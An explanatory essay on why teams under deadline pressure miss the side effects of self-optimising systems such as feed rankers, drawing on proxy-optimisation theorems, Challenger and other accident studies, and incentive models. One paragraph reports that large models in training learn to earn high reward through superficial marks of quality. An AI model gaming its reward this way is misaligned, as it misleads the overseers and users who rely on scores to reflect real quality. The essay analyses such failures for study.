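# Why Engineering Teams Under Time Pressure Miss the Side Effects of Self-Optimising Systems

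## What these systems do and how a side effect gets missed

A self-optimising system changes its own behaviour to raise a measured score, without a person approving each change. The most familiar example is the ranking software behind social media feeds. Other systems set prices, bid for advertising space, trade shares or learn to write answers that people rate highly. Engineers choose the score and build the system, which sometimes raises the score in ways that damage things the score does not measure. Researchers in AI safety, accident investigation and software engineering have studied why the people in charge often fail to foresee, notice or act on such damage, and whether time pressure makes these failures more likely.

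YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explained that the company had been choosing which videos to recommend by the number of clicks they received, and likened this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. The company's objective, meaning what it actually wanted, was for viewers to find videos they valued. Engineers give the system a measurable score in place of the objective, called a proxy, and here the proxy was clicks. A side effect is a change that the system causes in something its score does not count, and one soon appeared. Meyerson wrote in *YouTube Now* that the old design had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, some of them with cleavage in the thumbnail.

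When engineers replace a bad proxy, the new one also leaves things out. According to YouTube's later account, it added watch time in 2012 and accepted an immediate 20% drop in views. It then found that people sometimes regretted what they had stayed up watching. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Most viewers don't answer these surveys, so a second model predicts their ratings. Even a perfect survey would not have measured accuracy, since a viewer can be fully satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

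Feeds of this general design are still in use. X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). A model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, which presumably leaves fewer places where engineers have written in considerations other than engagement.

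Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how much engagement rankings differ from what users say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values by which to rank their own feeds, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the feeds young adults put together for themselves differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did. People do not always want what they say they want, so these results measure the distance between a proxy and one version of the objective, but do not measure harm.

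### Two goods and one score

Suppose a system divides 100 units of some resource, say space on a page, between a counted good *a* and an uncounted good *b*. The true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The score is √a alone. The system starts with 40 units on *a* and moves more units to *a*.

| Units on *a* | Units on *b* | Score (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
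|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Between 40 and 50, the score and the true value rise together, so a team that tests a modest change in this range has good evidence that raising the score helps. At 60, the true value is already falling but has only returned to its starting level, so even a team that measured it perfectly would see no loss compared with the start. Moving the final unit does the most harm, raising the score by 0.05 and lowering the true value by 0.95.

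Training runs for AI models show a similar curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward early in training reflects real quality, but later the model finds outputs that score well mainly because of superficial marks of quality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal counterpart. It shows that even a proxy with very little information about the true goal can improve on present performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable system maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A good test result from a weak version of a system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong version will behave.

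### The general result

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete list of goals does harm. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and true utility *U* rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is feasible only if a cost function *C(s)*, which also rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. The system optimises a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only *J* of them, fewer than *L*. Nobody ever revises the proxy, and the system raises it as high as it can.

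Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and raise the score, so the process would not have settled. The bottom row of the table shows the settled state.

Ending at the floor is not always a disaster, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it is. One is compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below it if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality,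 diversity and community well-being), of which the proxy counts two. Whichever two they pick, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but finds the second both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it shows only that value would fall if the floors were low enough. In his example, true value is the sum of two goods, and the system ends at a total of about 4.25 whether it starts with 2 of each or 3 of each. People are better off if the total started at 4 and worse off if it started at 6. The theorem is too strong because it excludes any value function with a limit to how bad things can get, such as √a + √b, which cannot go below zero.

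Neth's own condition, which he calls Actual Balance, does cover the two-goods example. It requires that some unmentioned good is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's. With *b* at zero, the best available value is 10, against 14.07 at the start, so full optimisation must end in a loss. This version seems more useful for a working team because it makes the danger depend on how much good the uncounted things do before the system arrives. Like the original, it concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the loss comes.

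A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A system might agree with its designers about the other three settings but rate the crash highest. The paper proves that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it gives only one state the wrong value. The proof shows that such a proxy could slip through a check, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

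Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. In their mathematical model, this guarantees steady improvement from a system that wastes no resources, as long as the system does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth objects that people must measure attributes to choose the right ones, and they adopted the proxy because those attributes were hard to measure. Even with those measurements, the guarantee no longer holds if the system changes the world faster than people can review it.

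### Where the miss happens

An organisation can miss a side effect at four stages. The examples below, apart from OpenAI's, come from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with older industrial disasters.

1. Nobody imagined it. The developers of an American healthcare model used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. They were worried about bias, yet did not see that the model would underrate the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for the same conditions.
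2. Nobody measured it. Three facial-recognition products performed far worse on women of colour, apparently because their makers had not tested them on a representative range of faces.
3. The warning did not reach those who decide. A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department exposed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model.
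4. They did not act on it. A former Meta employee, Frances Haugen, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls, and OpenAI released its 2025 GPT-4o update after some testers had said the model felt slightly off.

The stages are easier to describe separately than to tell apart in a real case. Most pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through the skin, are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had found this error and judged it acceptable, so more measurement would not have helped, even though the problem looks like a failure to measure to an outsider.

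Whether a miss was unforeseen or foreseen and ignored matters, because better foresight prevents only some of the first kind and none of the second. Kroll and colleagues argue that people wrongly treat disasters as freak events when the hazards were well known beforehand and went unaddressed for social, political and economic reasons. Their examples partly support this, but they are famous accidents that were investigated at length, and the same article describes failures caused by unforeseen interactions among parts that all worked. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, also makes it harder to judge which kind of miss occurred. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it leads investigators to dwell on what an operator did wrong and neglect what made sense at the time. When a hazard is said to have been known,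 it therefore matters who knew about it and how many other warnings they were dealing with at the time.

Many side effects fall between these two, where a team could foresee the kind of harm but not the details. Anyone who knows what the score measures has reason to suspect that the system will harm unmeasured things that compete for the same resources. The theorems don't show which of these will suffer first, and some are outside the software. Dobbe gives the example of a model that predicts crime. Police make more arrests in districts they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data, and the bias grows, even if the model passed a fairness test on its own. A team that treats the model as the whole system will not find this problem, even with more time.

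### Pressure, hazard and culture

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* and found that some define time pressure as an individual's perception that time is scarce relative to the task, and others as compression of a project's schedule. One measure of compression is the share of the estimated duration cut in negotiation with the customer, so a job estimated at ten months and promised in eight scores 0.2. Perception matters more for what people notice, so here time pressure means a team's sense that it has too little time for the work required. Tight schedules tend to produce it, but a team can feel rushed on a generous schedule, or calm on a tight one because it has not grasped how much work remains.

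Production pressure is the set of incentives and orders that put delivery ahead of checking. It can exist without a deadline, as when a company pays bonuses for launches but not for tests. Production pressure and deadlines often combine when a project runs late and, as Kroll and colleagues describe, managers make up the lost time by cutting safety margins. For example, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner. The *Scorpion* later sank, though investigators never determined why.

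A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Dobbe takes the idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who adds that the harm follows when that state coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. In the two-goods example, the hazard exists from the first day because the system is free to move every unit and nobody is watching *b*. True value is still rising then, which makes the hazard hard to take seriously. Organisations can also grow used to such states, which sociologists call normalisation of deviance.

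Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that shape how an organisation treats hazards. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating it as something managers can install like an operating system. Even where the culture allows a junior engineer to object to a launch, the objection stops the launch only if the organisation has already decided to accept the consequences of stopping.

The evidence comes in several kinds, each with different limits. Theory and formal models show how a team can miss a side effect, given certain assumptions, but not how often this happens. Experiments can isolate the effect of time pressure by assigning it at random, but they usually involve small tasks with little at stake. Statistical studies follow real projects, but hurried projects differ from unhurried ones in other ways too. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners believe and feel. Accident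 investigations and company reports examine a single failure in detail, but only after the outcome is known, and companies choose what to publish. Studies of remedies test explanations indirectly, since removing a supposed cause should have some effect. Of the 102 papers that Kuutila and colleagues collected, 12 were experiments, 13 were surveys and 12 analysed company data, while the largest group, 19, built and evaluated an artefact such as a simulation model. Nearly all of the papers concern ordinary software, which keeps doing what its programmers wrote until somebody changes it.

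## Theories of why organisations miss warnings

The oldest of these theories dates from 1936, when the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay listing five reasons why deliberate actions have unanticipated consequences. People may lack the knowledge to predict a result. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction false.

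Merton added that time and energy are scarce, so people often have good reason to act before they know everything they could find out. An engineering team that studied every possible side effect of a new feed would never release it. Some ignorance is therefore sensible, but it is hard to tell when it stops being so. Merton was mostly thinking of a single actor, though, and in a company one employee may know what another needs to know.

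### Disasters that build up slowly

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how knowledge fails to pass from one person to another. He began with the public inquiries into three British disasters. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, killing 116 children and 28 adults. Two years later an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a new automatic crossing at Hixon, killing 11 people. In 1973 a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed 50.

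*Man-Made Disasters* (Turner, 1978) describes a common sequence, which *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) sets out in detail. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During a long incubation period, people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict those beliefs. An incident then exposes the gap between the beliefs and reality, and disaster follows. Rescuers improvise, and eventually an inquiry leads people to revise their beliefs.

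Organisations overlook the contradictory events for several reasons. Experts hold rigid beliefs and discount complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, a local council engineer wrote to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger of coal slurry behind the school. People may also concentrate on a smaller and better-defined problem, which Turner called a decoy. At Hixon, the crew were worried about the overhead electric wires. For a team that runs a recommender system, a bug that slows the page might be a decoy, because engineers can see and fix it while failing to study a gradual change in what people watch.

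Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* summarises Turner's reasons why warnings go unused. Sometimes nobody has the information, or somebody has it but doesn't see its importance. Sometimes nobody puts the pieces together, or nobody passes the bad news up to senior managers. The information may also fit none of the organisation's categories. For example, a company with forms for outages and security breaches may have no form for a feed that makes its users lonelier, so an employee who notices the problem has nowhere to report it.

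Turner worked from inquiry reports, and he recognised that an inquiry turns a confused situation into a clear one, which adds to the hindsight bias described earlier.

### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the incubation period of the *Challenger* disaster from the viewpoint of the people involved. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup for the first. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had argued against going ahead in cold weather.

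The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how hot gas damaged the shuttle's O-rings, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected it to touch. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol blamed holes in the protective putty and began testing other ways of applying it.

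Space shuttle engineers concluded that a booster joint could tolerate erosion damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies this decision as the turning point, because it set a precedent for accepting erosion instead of eliminating it. When erosion happened again, engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted, and so treated a departure from the design as evidence for flying. The board compares their experience base to an elastic waistband, because when a shuttle came home safely with worse erosion, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

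A launch in January 1985 might have broken the pattern. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three exceptionally cold nights, and gas got past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affects the rings, but the work had low priority because the erosion of the first ring was within previous experience, the second ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. In July 1985, after the second ring in a different joint had eroded, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on later launches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, he then regularly waived it.

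Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains it by the order in which information arrived. Some signals were mixed, since a flight with erosion would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it was routine.

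The record of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it looked. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%.

### Structural secrecy and the burden of proof

NASA had a four-tier review before each launch, open to all and deliberately adversarial. Vaughan says that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring erosion, so the usual explanation, that subordinates hid bad news from the top, does not fit. Her explanation is structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines cause safety information to be lost without anyone hiding it. The upper tiers relied on the project groups for their engineering analysis. When those groups judged the erosion safe, the upper tiers based their next assessment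 on that conclusion. NASA's internal safety staff could not check it, since they could not run tests independently and depended on the organisation they were overseeing for money and authority.

People in charge can receive information about a problem without recognising it as a warning, because of how it is described. At NASA, they received the facts, but the problem was labelled as solved. Similarly, a machine-learning team could report a drop in some measure of user well-being as "within normal variation", and an executive who read that phrase would see the number but not recognise it as a warning.

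Objecting also became harder. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a reversed burden of proof. The organisation previously had to show that a launch was safe, but people who urged caution came to have to show that it was unsafe. On the eve of the launch, the organisation was demanding data on cold that the engineers had needed since 1985 but had been unable to gather because of the organisation's own priorities.

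### Did managers know what they were risking?

In a rival account, managers knowingly sacrificed safety to stay on schedule. Sociologists call such a manager an amoral calculator, someone who breaks a safety norm after weighing the gains against the likely consequences. Vaughan (1996) rejects this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, arguing that NASA's staff broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

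Evidence from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gives the rival account some support. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under load, although the designers had expected it to close. That October Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Two further memos went to his superiors in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either. By December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, but the flights continued. The commission also found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA played them down in management briefings, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the secrecy was unintended.

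Vaughan's best evidence is that NASA did stop flying for other faults. For example, it halted launches to repair a cracked fuel duct because engineers saw a clear threat to the vehicle. Managers who simply valued the schedule above their crews would have flown with the cracked duct too. The Columbia board agreed with her, and objected to the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because a person playing that game knows that the next shot may kill. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote the chapter that makes this argument, so the board's agreement is not independent support.

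The two accounts overlap. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan could accept that they should have known. The records establish that managers knew about the erosion, but not what each manager privately believed about the danger. Her account better explains why so many people agreed for so long, and why NASA stopped for some faults and not others. The Columbia board still held individuals accountable for their decisions.

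In Vaughan's account, NASA would delay its schedule for an obvious danger, but not for a thorough study of an ambiguous one that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. If the same holds elsewhere, the warnings that teams miss under time pressure should mostly be ones that need further work before anyone can tell how serious they are. The side effects of a system whose score is still rising often produce warnings of this kind.

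### Whether such accidents can be prevented

Turner and Vaughan both studied disasters with long histories of warnings, which suggests that somebody could have stepped in. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some accidents nobody can. He attributed these accidents to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

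Charles Perrow's main example of small faults combining into an accident was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, recounts how moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the cooling water. Backup valves had been left closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and another light misled the operators about it. Each fault was trivial, and before the accident nothing distinguished them from the countless other small defects in a working plant.

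Dangerous interactions become much more likely as a system gains parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts. If each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of interacting dangerously, a system with 10,000 parts (about 50 million pairs) should have one dangerous interaction roughly every 20 years, and a system with 100,000 parts (about 5 billion pairs) should have about five a year. Real parts are not all connected like this, but the number of possible interactions still grows much faster than the number of things an engineer can inspect.

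Perrow's claim was narrower than is often assumed. In passages that Bills and colleagues quote, he wrote that most accidents in risky systems come from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, and that a substantial minority come from unexpected interactions. He later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational causes. His main example, Three Mile Island, can also be read differently. Barkett and colleagues point out that operators there had spent years handling small anomalies with informal workarounds and without systematic reporting, much like what Vaughan described at NASA.

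A group of researchers centred on Berkeley studied organisations that rarely fail in demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues, staff in these organisations treat small irregularities as information about the state of the system, value maintenance work, and share overlapping duties so that they can check one another independently. When something fails, they try to improve the system before looking for someone to blame.

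This research shows that organisations can run complicated and dangerous operations well for long periods, but Perrow's argument may still apply to them, since a rare accident may not have happened yet. Overlapping duties also create new interactions. Some of these organisations' habits depend on having irregularities to examine. The crew of an aircraft carrier finds out within seconds whether a landing went wrong, whereas a recommender team may wait months for any sign of a side effect.

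Downer describes another kind of accident that better habits might not prevent. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight. Its designers had divided the skin into small panels so that any tear would stay within one or two of them, and had good engineering reasons to think this would work. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that results from a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems and to recur until engineers correct the belief. Both points seem relevant to machine learning, where a team may have sound evidence for a proxy that later fails.

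### Safety as a control problem

Leveson shifts attention from broken parts to missing control. In her model, as Dobbe presents it, a controller can be a person or a machine, and it needs four things:

- a goal that includes safety constraints;
- the ability to change the state of the process;
- feedback about that state;
- an accurate model of how the process behaves.

Accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too early or too late. This can happen even when no part malfunctions. In the earlier example of two goods and one score, the software works as designed, but there is no constraint on *b* and no feedback about it.

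Dobbe applies the model to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly using a system that classified them by risk. Officials acted on inputs they had no legitimate basis for using. They had no model of how a false accusation would affect a family and no constraint to prevent false accusations. Making the classifier's hardware and code more reliable would not have fixed any of these problems.

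Leveson's approach partly answers Perrow. Engineers need not predict every sequence of events if they can rule out the dangerous state that the sequences lead to. A rule that *b* must never fall below 50 units would prevent the loss in the two-goods example, whatever route the system took. But somebody has to know that *b* matters and be able to measure it, so the approach helps least when nobody has imagined the side effect.

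These theories place the miss at different stages, and they give different reasons to expect that more time would help.

| Theory | Where the miss happens | What more time could do |
|---|---|---|
| Merton | Nobody imagined the result, or people wanted the immediate gain too much to act on it | Reduce ignorance, but not the wish for a quick result |
| Turner | Nobody imagined it, nobody measured it, or the warning did not travel | Help if people also question their beliefs and listen to outsiders |
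| Vaughan | The warning reached decision-makers as a solved problem, so they did not act | Allow tests of ambiguous signs, if someone thinks them worth testing |
| Amoral calculator | Decision-makers understood the danger and did not act | Remove one motive for taking the risk |
| Perrow | Nobody imagined the combination of faults | Do little beforehand, but let operators intervene once trouble starts |
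| High-reliability research | Nobody followed up small irregularities, or the people who saw them could not get a hearing | Make room for maintenance and cross-checks |
| Leveson | Nobody set a constraint or built the feedback to enforce it | Help if the team spends it on constraints and feedback |

### Two applications to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from this literature are now at work in AI laboratories. The first is production pressure from competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from prior success, since each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. The third is structural secrecy, which arises because safety teams, product teams and leaders are separated and have different information and incentives. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, since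 laboratories define and run many of the evaluations meant to restrain them, much as Boeing employees did safety analysis on the regulator's behalf for the 737 MAX.

The paper has little evidence for the AI half of this comparison, as it largely admits. It cites safety researchers who have resigned publicly and companies that have revised their safety policies, but acknowledges that both would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. It proposes a test to distinguish the two explanations. If companies are learning, policy changes should follow new safety information, and if they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves. The test is practical because the policies and their revisions are public, but the paper does not carry it out.

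Kroll and colleagues claim that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually known. They sort the causes into six "unlearned lessons": poor risk perception, bad incentives, constant time pressure, a culture that discourages bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility down to operators. For each, they name a counterpart in AI, such as teams that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, or companies that rely on a human reviewer who has little control.

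Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of both rush and an accident with no single failed component. In their account of rush, the Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and the industry overlooked design flaws in its reactors. On the night of the accident, staff had delayed a safety test for hours so that the plant could keep supplying factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. In their account of the accident as one with no single failed component, people had made seemingly minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records of them. Both descriptions can be true, depending on what counts as "known". People may know that a reactor has flaws without being able to predict how those flaws will combine on a particular night.

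With *Challenger*, too, knowing about the erosion was different from believing that it would destroy the shuttle. Kroll and colleagues make a strong case that somebody usually knew the relevant facts, but a weaker one that the people in charge understood what the facts meant. For self-optimising systems, a loose standard of knowledge would not distinguish those that caused accidents from those that never hurt anyone. Any competent engineer knows that the score a system optimises leaves things out, so an investigator could say in either case that the hazard was known.

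### How far the analogy holds

The cases in both papers are famous because they ended badly. Perrow complained that accident investigators examine systems that failed and ignore systems with the same characteristics that did not. Their findings alone cannot show whether organisations that tolerate warnings are more likely to have a disaster. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and that investigators find a history of tolerated warnings in 9 of the 10. If 300 of the 1,000 tolerate warnings, their disaster rate is 3%, compared with 0.14% for the rest, and tolerating warnings looks very dangerous. If 900 of them do, the rate is 1% in both groups, and tolerating warnings does not predict disaster.

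Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review suggests that the process is common, but finding out whether it is dangerous would require comparing organisations with and without it.

Relying on past success should be an even worse mistake with self-optimising systems than it was at NASA. NASA changed the putty and other details of its boosters, but one flight was still reasonably good evidence about the next. A system that keeps learning after approval can change its behaviour from month to month, so its good record may come from a version that no longer exists.

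But normalisation may be harder to recognise in such a system. The shuttle's design allowed no erosion, so any erosion departed from the standard, and inspectors could measure the damage in thousandths of an inch. Few companies have written down how much a feed may harm its users' sleep or friendships. Barkett and colleagues note that common practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. A team can then drift a long way without breaking any rule.

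A self-optimising system may also have no single decision point at which engineers can object. NASA's managers had to approve each flight, so the engineers at least had a meeting where they could raise concerns, and an AI laboratory has a comparable moment when it releases a new model. A feed that updates itself every day has no such moment unless the company creates one, and its side effects can grow without anybody having decided to accept them.

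## Models of how deadlines crowd out checking

Turner, Vaughan and Perrow set out their theories in words, so they do not quantify how much checking a team loses when its deadline moves. Economists and engineers have modelled that loss more exactly. An invented example shows what their models need to explain.

A team has 100 hours before it launches a new ranking system. Building takes 60 hours, and the team spends the other 40 on review, looking for damage that the score does not measure. The chance of missing a given side effect after *h* hours of review is e^(−h/20), so each extra 20 hours cuts the chance by a little under two-thirds. After 40 hours, it is 14%. A manager then cuts the schedule to 70 hours. Building still takes 60, which leaves 10 for review, and the chance of missing the side effect rises to 61%.

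This result depends on the assumption that building takes a fixed 60 hours, so a 30% cut in the schedule removes 75% of the review time. The rise is much smaller if building time is cut too.

| Schedule | Hours of building | Hours of review | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 60 | 40 | 14% |
| 70 hours, building time fixed | 60 | 10 | 61% |
| 70 hours, the team builds faster | 50 | 20 | 37% |
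| 70 hours, both shrink in proportion | 42 | 28 | 25% |

People seem to work faster when rushed. Kuutila and colleagues found that most of the better studies of software teams reported higher productivity along with lower quality. Most cost-estimation and simulation models instead assume that compressing a schedule increases the total hours a project needs. If that assumption is right, building would take more than 60 hours, leaving less than 10 for review.

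The formula also assumes that enough review would find any side effect. If half of all side effects cannot show up until after launch, the same cut raises the chance of a miss from 57% to 80%, and even unlimited review would leave it at 50%.

The example does not explain why the team cuts review time rather than building time, or why it would not restore the lost hours next time.

### Rewards for what managers can measure

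Managers can usually see whether a team has built something, but not how carefully it looked for side effects. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot. Here the measurable task can stand for building and the other for review.

The employee puts effort *t₁* into building and *t₂* into review. The employer sees only a signal *x* = *t₁* + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². Pay is α*x* + β, so α is the strength of the reward and β is a fixed wage. Effort costs the employee *C*(*t₁*, *t₂*) and is worth *B*(*t₁*, *t₂*) to the employer. The employee also dislikes uncertain pay, to a degree *r*. The arrangement is therefore worth this much to the employee:

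α*t₁* + β − *C*(*t₁*, *t₂*) − ½*r*α²σ²

The employee keeps building until one more hour costs as much as it pays. Review earns nothing, so the employee does it only until a further hour would become a burden. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work for its own sake.) The employer, knowing all this, chooses the α that makes the total value to both sides as large as possible:

α = (*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂*²/*C₂₂*))

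*B₁* is the value of a little more building, and *B₂* is the value of a little more review. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* measure how quickly each activity becomes more tiring, and *C₁₂* measures how much more tiring review becomes when the employee does more building. The ratio *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is the amount of review that an extra hour of building displaces. The numerator is the value of an extra hour of building minus the value of the review it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further when the measurement is noisy.

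Suppose the measurement is perfect and an extra hour of either activity is worth 10. If building displaces no review, the best reward for building is 10 per hour. It falls to 5 if each hour of building displaces half an hour of review, and to zero if it displaces a full hour. If an extra hour of review is instead worth 30 and each hour of building displaces half an hour of it, the formula gives −5, so the employer would do best to discourage building.

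Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such rewards, because commercial buyers can specify quality and check it. A homeowner cannot easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice. In this version of the model, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide them between tasks. Any reward for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to neglect the unmeasured work entirely. If the job is worthless without some of that work, a fixed wage with no punctuality reward is best.

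This all-or-nothing result assumes that the builder treats an hour of one task as a perfect substitute for an hour of the other and takes no particular pride in the unmeasured part. An engineer who worries about users would still do some review. But the effect runs in the same direction whenever the two activities compete for the same attention. The builder is then in much the same position as the software in the two-goods example.

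The model concerns production pressure more than time pressure. It implies that a team with a generous schedule and a large launch bonus will neglect review, while a rushed team on flat pay may not. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from other kinds of work. For example, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits their account of pay but does not test whether launch bonuses reduce checking.

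Their analysis of job design suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. In a machine-learning company, that would mean separate reviewers on a fixed salary. The drawback, if Vaughan is right, would be more structural secrecy.

### Hidden shortcuts

Engineers can also hide the loss of quality from their managers. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was late with the software for a new factory. To meet the deadline, the developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their role would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

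Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled this choice in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). Two developers report to the same manager, and each has a probability *p* of getting a deadline too short for good work. Neither knows the other's deadline. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can ask for more time or take a shortcut that the manager will not detect. Asking for more time carries a career penalty *C*, but only if the other developer appears to be on schedule. Shortcuts harm the company's reputation, and each developer loses *Q₁* if one of them takes a shortcut and *Q₂* if both do. *C* is larger than *Q₂*, which is larger than *Q₁*.

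If a developer has an unrealistic deadline and a colleague who always admits to delays, asking for more time brings a loss of *C* only when the colleague's deadline is realistic. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*. A shortcut brings a certain loss of *Q₁*. Honesty is at least as good as the shortcut when (1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q₁*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ 1 − *Q₁*/*C*.

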